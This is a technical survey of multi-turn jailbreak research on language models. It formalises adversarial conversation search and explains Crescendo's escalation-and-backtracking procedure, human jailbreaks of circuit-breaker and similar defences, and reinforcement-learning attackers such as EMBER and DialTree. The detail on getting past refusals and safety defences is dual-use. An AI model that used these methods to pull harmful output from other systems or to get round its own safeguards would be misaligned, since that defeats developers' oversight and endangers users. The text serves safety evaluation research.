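# Adversarial Search over Interaction Histories: Finding the Conversations That Lead AI Models to Harmful Behaviour

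## How a conversation becomes a search problem

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before somebody else does. To red-team a language model, an *attacker*, which may be a person, a script or another language model, sends messages to the *target model* and looks for a reply that the developer wanted to rule out, such as dangerous instructions or an unauthorised payment. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2025) treats this as a special case of searching for inputs that bring out a chosen behaviour, harmful or not.

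In the simplest test, a tester sends one message, reads the reply and starts afresh. This needs few resources and is easy to repeat, but it only examines how the model behaves without any conversation history. A chat model produces each reply by continuing all the text in its context window (the text it can take into account at one time), including its own earlier answers. The same request can therefore get a refusal at the first turn and an answer at the sixth. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives an example that involves no attacker: a request that looks ordinary alone may mean something different after earlier signs of distress, and those signs may have appeared in a different conversation. The model's own replies matter too. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026)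 observed that explicit refusals left in the conversation act as examples and reinforce further refusals.

Testers therefore need to test the *interaction history*, which is the ordered record of all of a model's inputs and outputs, within one session or across several. A *session* is one continuous conversation or task, and the context window empties when the session ends.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with multi-turn attacks. Single prompts succeeded against GPT-5.4 2.74% of the time and multi-turn attacks 24.68%; for Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were 2.19% and 11.16%. Against three Amazon Nova models, multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single prompts, and the gap for Nova Lite was almost 35 percentage points. The two tests used different attack material, so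 these gaps do not isolate the effect of adding turns, and Conley and Chang call their design comparative rather than causal. Still, a model's rank on one test was a poor guide to its rank on the other.

Other results differ on how much extra turns help. *MultiBreak* (2026) kept the harmful goals the same and found that success rose with the number of turns. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that authorise payments, found almost the whole gain from extra turns in one attack category, where unpermitted transfers rose from 1 in 2,184 attempts to 112 in 2,183. In the category with the most attempts, they rose from 5 in 18,885 to 13 in 17,666. Among the older results that Li and colleagues collected, one single-turn method succeeded against GPT-4o on 70.5% of goals, compared with 46.0% for a well-known multi-turn method of gradual escalation, so extra turns do not strengthen every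 attack. They give access to some failures that depend on earlier turns, and the number of such failures varies a good deal by model and technique.

### The search, stated formally

Number the turns t = 1, 2, …, T. Let u_t be the attacker's message at turn t, r_t the target's reply, and h_t = (u_1, r_1, …, u_t, r_t) the history so far. Each turn has four steps, in which "~" means "drawn at random from":

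1. The attacker chooses a message in the light of the history: u_t ~ π(· | h_(t−1)).
2. The target replies to the message and the history together: r_t ~ P(· | h_(t−1), u_t).
3. The new pair joins the record: h_t = (h_(t−1), u_t, r_t).
4. A judge J scores the result, and the attacker continues, retries or stops.

The rule π is the attacker's *policy*, and one complete run is a *trajectory*. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes essentially this loop, with a judge that may use the latest reply alone or the whole history. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) models it as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. The states are conversation histories, the actions are messages, and the target's reply determines the next state.

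The *judge* is whatever decides whether a response counts as harmful. It is often another language model that returns a yes or no, a score, or both. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of test goals for which the judge records a success, and ASR@k allows k attempts at each goal. The *query budget* is the number of calls the attacker may make to the target, including retries and restarts.

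An ASR means little without its call budget. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) limited each run to 20 calls. One automated attacker succeeded against GPT-4o on 24.4% of goals with one run per goal and on 42.2% with five runs, or up to 100 calls. The judge's labels also need checking. In one of the paper's transcripts, the judge recorded a success but gave the response a risk score of only 35 out of 100. Conley and Chang describe ASR as a rate under a particular labelling rule, which falls short of measuring real-world harm.

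### Fixed sequences, reactive policies and the size of the space

An attacker can write a fixed sequence of messages (u_1, …, u_T) in advance and send them regardless of the model's replies. Alternatively, the attacker can use a reactive policy, reading each reply before choosing the next message. Zhang and colleagues call the first mode offline and the second online.

Stored test conversations are of the fixed kind, and they become less useful as newer models are released. Huang and colleagues found that models released within a year of one such test from February 2024 had nearly solved it, while a search that adapted to the newer models still found failures of the same type. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a related problem. During limited internal use, a long-running model showed failures that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had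 not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had seen.

Whether reacting to the target's replies makes an attack stronger, or only easier to find, depends on whether those replies are random. If the target always gives the same reply to the same history, a policy without randomness of its own produces exactly one trajectory, and sending the same messages without reading the replies would give the same result. Most deployed models generate replies partly at random, so reacting can make an attack stronger. For example, an opening might bring a guarded reply half the time and a chatty one the other half, with one follow-up that works only after the guarded reply and another that works only after the chatty one. A fixed sequence of that opening and one of the follow-ups succeeds half the time, while a policy that picks the follow-up based on the reply succeeds every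 time.

The space of sequences is already far too large to try out. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, take a benchmark of 20 attack conversations, each five messages long. That makes 100 individual messages, and if any message can stand at any of the five turns there are

100^5 = 10^10

possible sequences. At one conversation per second a tester would need about 317 years to get through them. The original 20 make up two billionths of the total.

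There are even more reactive policies. If the attacker notices only whether each reply is a refusal, a five-turn policy needs a message for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, which gives 100^31 = 10^62 policies. Both figures are underestimates, because real attackers can write any message rather than choosing from a list of 100.

### Why the best next move can be the wrong one

Greedy search can fail even in a tree with two turns. It deals with the large number of branches by trying a few messages, keeping the one whose reply scores highest, and repeating. Suppose a judge scores the replies in a two-turn tree from 0 to 10, and only a 10 counts as harmful.

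| Opening | Score after turn 1 | Follow-up | Score after turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | C | 5 |
| A | 4 | D | 3 |
| B | 1 | C | 2 |
| B | 1 | D | 10 |

The greedy attacker opens with A, because 4 beats 1, then takes C and finishes at 5. The harmful endpoint lies behind B, which looked like the worse opening. To find it, the attacker has to value an opening by what can follow:

V(h_(t−1)) = max over u_t of E[ V(h_t) ], where V(h_T) is the final score

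Here E is the average over the target's possible replies. By this measure A is worth 5 and B is worth 10. In a tree this small, looking ahead takes six calls to the target instead of four, provided that the tester can return to the position after each opening. With 100 messages and five turns, the same calculation takes about ten billion calls, so practical methods have to estimate V or do without it. Belaire and colleagues train a model to estimate it. They stress that this is difficult because the informative signal, a successful attack, may arrive only at the end of a long conversation, which leaves little to learn from before then.

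Novikova and colleagues tested whether a high judge's score partway through an attack meant that success was near. On one of their two benchmarks, attacks that left the lowest band (0–20 on a 100-point scale) were two to five times as likely to succeed later. Above that band, higher scores added little. Attacks that reached the top band without succeeding went on to succeed 8.7% of the time, against 18.8% for those that peaked between 40 and 60. Part of that reversal comes from their search rule, which kept a turn only if it beat the best score so far, so almost no turn could be kept after a near-miss at 90. The result shows that a judge's score can indicate that the target has begun to engage, but not how close the attack is to success. It does not show that promising openings generally lead to dead ends.

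### Three questions about the same tree

People who ask whether a model is "safe over many turns" may have any of three questions in mind. One is whether a harmful history exists at all:

∃ h_T such that P(h_T) > 0 and J(h_T) = 1

where P(h_T) is the probability that the target gives those replies to those messages. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, which deals with systems such as cars and aircraft, call the search for such a case *falsification*. A single transcript settles the matter when the answer is yes. A failed search settles nothing unless it covered every possibility, and for that reason Corso and colleagues treat proof of safety as a separate task. Wang and colleagues add that, in a large enough space, a harmful conversation can be found for any language model, so its mere existence is no use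 for comparing one model with another. This seems right, if only because a model that samples its words gives almost any text some minute probability.

A second question asks how often harm occurs when the messages come from a stated distribution D:

p_D = Pr[ J(r_t) = 1 for some t ≤ T ], with u_1, …, u_T drawn from D

Tests on a random sample from D can put statistical bounds on p_D, but those bounds apply only to D. If D does not resemble what users or attackers really send, a small p_D is weak evidence that harmful behaviour will be rare in practice.

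The remaining question concerns the most damaging attacker in some class Π:

ρ_T(Π) = inf over π in Π of Pr[ every turn t ≤ T stays safe ]

The infimum, "inf", is the lowest probability of staying safe that attackers in Π can force or come arbitrarily close to forcing. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) defines its guarantee this way, for attackers who see the state of the conversation before each move. The guarantee therefore depends on which attackers Π includes. The paper's formal guarantee covers small edits to reference messages, such as a few changed characters, but not attackers who work at the level of meaning.

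If we treat the replies as fixed, the toy tree contains a harmful history. An attacker who picks both moves by coin toss finds it a quarter of the time, so p_D = 0.25. An attacker who can choose freely can always reach it, so ρ = 0. If Π contains only attackers who open with A, then ρ = 1, and the guarantee is true but doesn't cover the harmful history. In large spaces, the gap between random and deliberate attackers can be enormous. If 1,000 of 10^10 sequences are harmful, uniform random sampling finds one about once in ten million tries, while an attacker who already knows one may succeed on every attempt.

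The quantities p_D and ρ constrain each other. When D describes the behaviour of an attacker in Π, p_D is at most 1 − ρ, so an attacker in Π who succeeds 30% of the time shows that ρ is at most 0.7. Red-teaming can only lower this upper bound. Establishing a lower bound on ρ requires a proof, which rests on assumptions about the target that need justification.

### What carries over from one message to the next

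So far, the history has represented everything that shapes the target's next reply. The full *model state* has up to three parts: the context, a stored memory M_t, and the weights θ_t, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Most chat models are *frozen*, meaning their weights do not change during use. Some systems also write notes in one session and read them in later ones, and a few experimental designs update some of their weights on the input they are processing.

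| What persists | To reset it | To copy it | To inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | Start a new session | Resend the same list of messages | Read the transcript; hidden instructions may stay out of view |
| Context and memory M_t | Also erase or restore the memory store | Also duplicate the store | Also read the stored records, given access |
| Context, any memory, and changed weights θ_t | Also reload the saved starting weights | Also save the current weights | Read the changed numbers, which do not reveal in plain terms what the model learned |

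The setting in the first row is the easiest for testers. Novikova and colleagues point out that a tester using a developer interface supplies the whole message list with each call. The tester can therefore *backtrack*, deleting a refused turn and trying another from the same point. The tester still knows about the refusal, but it no longer appears in the target's input. Control is still incomplete, because the randomness settings on such interfaces do not guarantee identical replies to the same list, and the tester cannot observe the target's internal disposition to refuse. Li and colleagues treat the transcript as an observable stand-in for that hidden state.

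When a model has memory, earlier conversations can affect its responses in a new chat. One protective use of this is ChatGPT's "safety summaries", which OpenAI introduced in May 2026. These are short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others, though the company does not give the baseline rates. Memory of this kind can help a model recognise a threat spread over several sessions, but a memory store that accepts text from an attacker could also carry the attack into later sessions.

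Changed weights are harder to handle because a transcript is no longer enough to recreate the target. A tester with ordinary remote access usually cannot save or reload the weights.

A thousand trials against a frozen model without memory all start from the same state, so the share that fail is a valid estimate of p_D. But if changes to memory or weights persist and nobody resets them, the first trial alters the system used in the second, and the order of the tests becomes part of the history being tested.

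## Crescendo: gradual escalation with retries

A tester who can return a frozen model to an earlier point in a conversation can back up after a refusal and try a different message. Crescendo, an attack developed by Microsoft researchers, makes heavy use of this. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes an attacker who opens with a harmless question near the forbidden subject and asks for slightly more at each turn. Later messages refer to something the target has just written and mostly don't name the goal, so a filter that reads each user message separately has little to detect.

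### The search procedure

People can run Crescendo by hand. The automated version, Crescendomation, uses one language model to write the messages and others to judge the replies; in the original experiments GPT-4 did both jobs. The program keeps two records. H_T is the conversation that the target sees, and H_A is the attacker's private log of questions, summaries of replies and judges' verdicts. Each round has four steps:

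1. The attacker model reads the goal, H_A and the latest reply, then writes a message.
2. The program adds the message to H_T, and the target replies.
3. A refusal judge checks whether the target refused or a content filter stepped in. If so, the program deletes the message from H_T, marks it as refused in H_A and goes back to step 1. It may do this ten times in a run.
4. Otherwise the reply stays in H_T. Another judge returns a yes or no, a percentage for how far the reply completes the task, and a written reason, all of which go into H_A.

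GPT-4 sometimes judged that a reply did the task but still marked it as a failure because it was unsafe, so another judge checks its written reason.

In the notation of the previous section, the attacker's policy is π(· | H_A), where H_A includes the deleted attempts, while the target's reply depends only on H_T.

Crescendomation's search is narrow: it follows a single line of conversation, never compares candidate messages, and goes back only after a refusal, and then by only one turn. It has no rule for undoing a step that the target accepted but that does not lead to the harmful behaviour. In the two-turn tree of the previous section, an attacker that opened with A would get a cooperative answer and stay on that branch. It could open with B only in a new run, which is one reason to run the program several times on each task.

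The judge matters to this kind of search even though the attacker only reads its percentage score as text. *D-Judge* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites the target's replies, keeping their meaning, so that the attacker's judge misscores them. Rewriting only the first reply lowered attack success. A related test used X-Teaming, an attack that normally refines a message until the judge's score improves. The attack succeeded less often as the experimenters let more turns pass without an improvement. Crescendo uses its scores more loosely, so the size of the effect may differ.

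### What the 2024 experiments found

Russinovich and colleagues first tried ten tasks by hand on seven systems: ChatGPT with GPT-4, two versions of Gemini, Claude 2 and 3, and the open models LLaMA-2 70b and LLaMA-3 70b. With up to four attempts per task, they succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and system. The tasks varied widely in seriousness, from drug and weapon instructions to a rant full of swearing and a story in which one man cuts another with a knife.

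The main automated test used 50 tasks from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with ten runs per task and ten rounds per run. The average success rate per run was 56.2% against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. At least one of the ten runs succeeded for 98% of tasks against GPT-4 and 100% against Gemini Pro. If a refused attempt uses up a round, as it does in the published pseudocode, ten runs make at most 100 calls to the target per task.

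The abstract reports that Crescendomation outperformed rival methods on GPT-4 by 29–61%, which is the gap as a share of Crescendomation's own success rate. In percentage points, the lead was 16 to 34. The methods also had unequal call budgets. One rival puts about a hundred examples into one long message, so each of its runs makes one call, while a Crescendomation run may make ten. Zhang and colleagues warn that a larger search budget can by itself produce this sort of lead.

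Escalation was not always necessary. On a set of 15 tasks and five models, the quickest success took only one turn in 13 of the 75 task-model combinations. Replaying the questions from a successful conversation against a different model worked well for some tasks, with success rates of at least 90% on election misinformation, but almost never worked for others. The researchers replayed the questions unedited, even where they referred to something that only the original model had written. For the harder tasks, then, the attack depended partly on reading the model's replies.

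All of these targets are now old, but researchers still use the procedure. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, ran 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks on four open models, with at most eight turns and two backtracks, and their judge scored 69.6% as successes. The attacker model had only 8 billion parameters. Researchers also use Crescendo to test defences. Liu and colleagues, for instance, compared it with their certified bounds as an empirical check, although the certificate does not cover Crescendo.

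### Human testers against four defences

In a further test on 100 tasks from HarmBench, another public collection, Crescendomation failed on nine, and Russinovich and colleagues then completed all nine by hand. That suggests people were still the better searchers. A much larger experiment with human testers took place the same year at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company. Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, took 240 HarmBench requests and four defended versions of the same small Llama 3 model:

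- RR, the "circuit breaker" defence, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, which often turns the output into gibberish.
- LAT trains the model to behave safely while the trainers disturb its internal activity.
- DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.
- CYGNET is a closed commercial system that also uses circuit breaking.

An experienced tester had 30 minutes for each request. If the attempt failed, another tester could start afresh without seeing the earlier work. A reviewer checked each apparent success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third tester could try. GPT-4o then discarded some of the jailbreaks the reviewers had approved. The six automated attacks each delivered a single prompt.

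| Defence | Human testers | Any of six automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (from its developers' paper) | 0% (from its developers' paper) |

The gap is large for every defence, but it combines the effects of several differences between the human and automated attacks. Up to three human testers attempted each request, over many turns and with no limit on messages. Two of the automated attacks could read the model's weights, which the human testers could not. Crescendo would have been the natural control because it is automated and multi-turn, but its code was not yet public. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. This shows that the testers found extra turns useful, but not how well they would have done with a single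 message.

A firmer result is that the automated scores ranked the defences badly. They made CYGNET look safer than RR, but human testers broke CYGNET more often. CYGNET's automated scores of zero come from a separate experiment that may have used different standing instructions, so the comparison is only approximate. Even so, a developer who relied on those scores would have been far too confident in CYGNET.

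### What it is worth to delete a refusal

A simple calculation shows why backtracking is such a strong move. Suppose an attack needs five accepted steps, the target refuses each message 30% of the time independently of the others, and a refusal left in the conversation ruins it. An attacker who has to start again after every refusal needs five acceptances in a row, which takes on average

(0.7^(−5) − 1) / 0.3 ≈ 16.5 messages.

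An attacker who can delete the refused message needs only five acceptances in total, which takes 5 / 0.7 ≈ 7.1 messages on average. A ten-step attack takes about 115 messages with restarting and 14 with backtracking, because the expected number of messages grows exponentially with the length of the attack under restarting but only linearly under backtracking. Real refusals are not independent, since a model that rejects one wording will often reject the next, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how many messages any particular model would require.

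Russinovich and colleagues tested Crescendo on GPT-4 with zero, five or ten backtracks allowed. The election task succeeded every time, even without any, but the task of writing extremist propaganda became hard without them. Doubling the number of rounds made up for part of the loss.

In 2024, whether an ordinary chat user could backtrack depended on the product. ChatGPT and Gemini let users edit an earlier message, and the Microsoft researchers used that feature in their manual attacks. On services without it, they started over. CYGNET's chat page ended the conversation as soon as its circuit breaker fired, but its developer interface let the user continue. Li, Han and colleagues therefore counted only successes before the circuit breaker fired. Including later ones would have raised the human success rate from 70.4% to 77.5%. A provider can also log refused messages, even if the user removes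 them from the visible conversation, and take action against the account. So success rates with free backtracking are a fair measure of what a developer-interface user can do, but they are probably too high for someone using a chat window where they can't backtrack.

Scale AI's testers could also go back to an earlier point in a conversation and branch from there. One tester reported that a single gibberish reply from RR spoiled everything after it and forced a branch or a restart. Another suspected that LAT still reacted to deleted messages, so they asked harmless questions between attempts, without knowing whether this helped.

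The effect of leaving a refusal in the conversation varies by model. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine production models for a contentious opinion about some class of institutions, either directly or after an unrelated request designed to draw a refusal. The earlier exchange significantly lowered compliance on five models, by 12 to 31 percentage points, but raised it by 17 points on Claude Opus 5. These requests were for opinions, not dangerous instructions, but the results show that "always delete the refusal" is a rule of thumb that testers need to check on each model.

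### Why gradual escalation works

The original paper tests this in a small experiment on LLaMA-2 70b. Because the model is open, the researchers could read the probability that its reply would begin with "Sure", which usually signals compliance, or with "I", which usually begins a refusal. They used a three-message conversation about swearing: a general question, a question about one particular word, and a request to use that word, referred to only as "it". With all three messages, the estimated chance of compliance was 99.9%. Without the opening question, it was 17.3%. When the last message named the word, the chance fell below 1%, even with the same history. This is one mild example with a crude measure, but compliance in it depended on both the earlier messages and a final request that didn't name the word.

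Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked inside a model with the circuit-breaker defence. For every token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a long list of numbers at each layer, its internal *representation*. Circuit-breaker training takes examples of harmful text and minimises

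max(0, cos(x_original, x_defended)),

where x_original and x_defended are the two models' representations of the same text and the cosine measures how closely they point in the same direction. The loss reaches zero once the directions are at right angles, so that the defended model no longer processes harmful text in the old way. A second term keeps harmless text as it was.

The defence works well against single-turn attacks. Its developers reported an average success rate of 3.8% for those that were not in its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo on ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns and ten backtracks, and their judge scored 54.2% of attacks on the defended model as successful, against 64.2% on the undefended one. The 3.8% comes from a different experiment, so the 10-point gap between the two models is the better estimate of how much the defence helped here.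 Rates for individual goals ranged from 7.1% to 94.4%. These are not multiples of 5%, as they would be with the planned 20 runs per goal, so some runs must not have been counted. The judge's scores also did not always match the researchers' own assessment of success, and for the internal measurements they used five successful conversations they had written by hand.

They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads representations, to tell harmful from harmless replies to single prompts. It classified more than 99% of unseen tokens correctly. Then they took the final harmful reply from each conversation and passed it through the model with only the last turn as context, then the last two, and so on. As the history grew, the probe tended to label less of the same reply as harmful, and the largest drop usually came with the first added turn. When the researchers replaced the history with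 a blunt statement of the goal, the share labelled harmful rose sharply. The probe was thus more likely to classify the same text as harmless when it followed a gentle conversation, which would explain why a defence based on the representations of single harmful prompts fails to trigger.

They also hid the target's earlier replies from the model while it processed the final one. In some conversations this made the final reply look more harmful, so the earlier replies had been helping the attack. In others it made little difference, and the attack seems to have depended mostly on the attacker's messages.

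*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, September 2026), a broader study, appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. It covered three open models and three attack methods, including Crescendo. Husieva and Alvarez computed a "harmfulness direction" by subtracting the average representation of harmless conversations from that of harmful ones, then measured how well position along this direction separated the two groups. Separation improved as conversations went on. The harmfulness direction was also only weakly aligned with a second direction, which distinguished successful from failed attacks and which they treat as a rough stand-in for refusal. They conclude that multi-turn attacks do not work by hiding harmfulness from the model.

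The measurements are compatible because they concern different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the tokens of the target's reply and tested which side of a boundary learned from single prompts they fell on. Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the attacker's message and tested whether harmful and harmless conversations differed at all. A harmful conversation can be easy to tell from a harmless one and still fall on the harmless side of a boundary learned from single prompts. Both studies give reason to distrust detectors trained only on single prompts.

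Their interpretations are harder to reconcile, and neither is fully supported by its data. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Crescendo tricks the model, but they admit that their probe may be detecting a difference between short and long inputs rather than harmfulness. Husieva and Alvarez say their main finding may arise simply because later messages in an attack are more explicit. The direction they use to separate successes from failures could also partly reflect conversation length. Ozmen and Majumdar found that a classifier could separate successful from failed Crescendo attacks almost perfectly, mostly because successes stop early (after 3.3 turns on average) while failures run to the turn limit. Once they cut all conversations to the same length, the classifier did only moderately better than chance. Neither representation study changed the harmfulness signal directly to test whether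 the model's behaviour would change, so the cause of the compliance is still unknown.

### The foot in the door

Crescendo's inventors compare it to the *foot-in-the-door* effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In the classic experiment, people who had put up a small road-safety sign were later much more willing to accept a large, ugly one. *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025) hypothesizes that language models behave similarly, so that a model that has answered a slightly harmful request is more likely to answer a more harmful one.

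There is good behavioural evidence for something like this. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three recent reasoning models how to make regulated drugs. Asking an easier chemistry question first raised average compliance from 47% to 83%. They suggest that models learn this pattern from human text, in which people tend to follow through on commitments. But asking the easier question first also added a detailed, helpful chemistry answer to the context, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having agreed from the effect of that text.

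Two other results count against a simple commitment explanation. When Jordan opened with a harmless factual question on the same topic, compliance with the later request fell on all nine models, by 18 points on average. An agreeable start is evidently not enough, and the early request may have to be a smaller version of the same act. Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted whole Crescendo conversations into a single user message and removed the markers that identify the assistant's turns. The internal measurements barely changed, and the attack generally still worked. If the model complied to stay consistent with its own past behaviour, presenting that behaviour as the user's text should have weakened the effect. A model might still recognise the passage as a conversation it had taken part in, however. Husieva and Alvarez also found that flattening a conversation usually made its harmfulness harder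 to separate, so turn boundaries may matter for some signals.

The analogy is most useful for planning an attack or a test, because it suggests making related requests in small steps and getting the model to agree early on. It does not explain why the circuit-breaker defence works against single prompts but fails at the end of a conversation. The internal measurements offer an explanation, but testers cannot yet use them to choose the next prompt.

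If the attack succeeds mainly because of the accumulated text, the turns matter mostly as a way of producing that text. *M2S* (2025) supports this, because converting multi-turn attacks into single prompts often preserved their success rate and sometimes raised it. A developer can therefore turn conversations found by a multi-turn search into single-prompt tests, which take far fewer model calls to repeat. Crescendo still has to find the conversation first, which requires a target that answers, a judge to score the answers and, for the harder tasks, a way to remove a refused question from the history.

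## EMBER and DialTree: attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Crescendo's attacker keeps no experience from earlier runs, because every run starts with the same model and an empty log. *Reinforcement learning* stores that experience in the attacker's weights. The attacker holds many conversations with a target, a program scores them, and training makes the messages from higher-scoring conversations more likely. Most of the search happens during training, and the finished attacker may need only a few messages per goal.

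EMBER, which Google DeepMind published in December 2025, uses this approach to look for several kinds of failure, including jailbreaks. DialTree, which researchers from Oracle and two American universities presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, looks for jailbreaks in conversations of up to five turns.

### Three ways to learn about a target

Huang and colleagues, who built EMBER, sort methods for finding failures into three families, according to how each one learns about the target.

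- *Prior knowledge only.* People write the test conversations, or a language model writes them from a description of the goal. Nobody consults the target, so every model gets the same tests.
- *Offline interaction.* The attacker learns from exchanges with the target that its own current strategy did not produce. Huang and colleagues used 140,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and trained a model to work backwards from the target's answer to a prompt that would produce it. They also place here an unmodified model that reads the target's earlier replies before writing each message.
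- *Online interaction.* The attacker sends its own messages to the target, and the outcomes change how it writes the next ones.

"Offline" has a different meaning here from the one in the first section, where it described a fixed sequence of messages.

EMBER, an online method, needed a few thousand calls to the target for each task. The offline method needed a dataset 10 to 100 times larger, but that data can be reused for many test goals, while an online attacker has to start again for each new kind of failure. Huang and colleagues think the offline approach could become competitive for a tester with more than about 100 goals.

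### How EMBER trains its attacker

One round of training has five steps:

1. The program picks a test goal and, for some tasks, an existing conversation to continue.
2. The attacker writes a group of different next messages. The target answers each one, and if the attacker has further turns, each conversation continues along a single line.
3. A rule or a judge model gives each finished conversation k a reward r_k.
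4. The program compares that reward with the rest of the group: A_k = (r_k − μ) / σ, where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. A_k is the conversation's *advantage*.
5. The program adjusts the attacker's weights so that the tokens in conversations with a positive advantage become more likely and those in conversations with a negative advantage less likely.

If one conversation out of four succeeds, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. The success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, the rewards don't differ, so the attacker learns nothing from the group. This comparison within a group is the core of *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced for training models on mathematics. The group average replaces a separate model that estimates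 V, the value of a position. EMBER's main experiments used a close variant of GRPO.

Step 5 applies only to tokens that the attacker wrote. The target's replies stay in the conversation as context, but the attacker did not choose them, and training on them would push the attacker towards writing like an assistant. This was already a problem, because the attacker model usually stayed in the user's role for only two turns before it went back to answering as an assistant.

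A plain version of this loop produced attackers that sent the same message at every turn, to which the target gave the same reply. Huang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for reusing runs of words from one turn to the next. They also made the attacker write a short strategy s before each message x, so that

P(x) = Σ over s of P(s) · P(x | s).

The split lets the attacker explore a few broad approaches instead of searching through millions of wordings. In an ablation on one task, it raised success from about 40% to almost 80%. Adding examples of good strategies to the instructions gave no further gain. The main results for the same task and target peak at 58.0%, so the ablation is better evidence that the split helps than of how well EMBER performs overall.

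### What the 45%, 19% and 77% measure

Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker against five open models: Mistral 7B v0.3, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B. In the *self-affirmation* task, the attacker tries to make the target retract a correct answer to a factual question. In *inference memory*, it tries to get a reply that ignores a preference or restriction the user has mentioned, such as an allergy. In *jailbreaking*, it tries to make the target produce or endorse a harmful statement from AdvBench.

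For each task and target, one attacker wrote a single turn and another wrote two. The headline success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% take the better of the two for each target and then average over the targets. Averaging the published results for each attacker separately gives a different picture:

| Task | One turn | Two turns | Better of the two for each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-affirmation | 41.8% | 38.7% | 45.1% |
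| Inference memory | 14.6% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Jailbreaking | 76.8% | 35.0% | 77.0% |

The 77% comes almost entirely from single-turn attacks. The jailbreaking task starts without any history, so its one-turn attacker is a single-prompt attack. It did best on four of the five targets, and on Qwen3-8B it succeeded 74.3% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the two-turn attacker. The other two tasks start from an existing conversation, so even their one-turn attackers exploit a longer history.

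The inference memory results also complicate the paper's case for online methods. Handwritten tests from an existing benchmark succeeded 25% of the time on average, compared with 19% for EMBER. They did better than EMBER on the three smaller targets (35–40%) and worse on the two larger ones (5%). The benchmark supplied only 20 usable cases, so each one changes a target's success rate by five percentage points.

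In a further test on self-affirmation, with Mistral as the target, the attacker succeeded less often as its turns increased from one to three. Huang and colleagues suggest that more turns make it harder to tell which message earned the reward. They also suggest that an untrained attacker tends to try direct approaches, so it rarely samples the indirect ones that would benefit from a longer conversation. If so, the decline reflects the difficulty of training and doesn't show that targets become safer as a conversation goes on.

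### DialTree: training on branching conversations

EMBER's conversations branch only at the attacker's first message. In DialTree, which Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) present in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, conversations can branch at every turn. Like Belaire and colleagues, Guo and colleagues treat an attack as a Markov decision process. DialTree's state contains the goal, the conversation so far and the attacker's private reasoning. An action is a new piece of reasoning plus a message. The target sees only the messages and its own replies.

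The attacker first learns to imitate 397 example conversations, which weakens its tendency to refuse and teaches it the required format. It then trains by reinforcement learning on 500 goals. At each state, the attacker writes several candidate messages (four in the main experiments), and the target answers each one. A classifier checks whether each reply is harmful. If a reply is not harmful, the attacker can branch again from the new state.

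A full tree with four branches at each of five turns would take 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 calls for a single goal. DialTree therefore prunes branches where the attacker broke the format, then branches that have drifted off the subject. If too many remain, it keeps a random selection, so an opening with a low early score is as likely to be kept as one with a high score. The subject filter might still remove a very indirect opening.

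Each surviving path gets a reward of 1 if the classifier marked any of its replies as harmful, and 0 otherwise. In the two-turn tree of the first section, only opening B followed by D leads to a harmful reply. The rewards are therefore 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages are the same as in the earlier example, −0.58 for each failed path and +1.73 for the successful one. Opening B is on one failed path and the successful one, so its advantages add up to +1.15. Opening A is on two failed paths, so its advantages add up to −1.15. Training therefore makes the attacker more likely to open with B, even though A looked better after the first turn. Independent conversations would rarely repeat an opening word for word, so they would not allow such a direct comparison.

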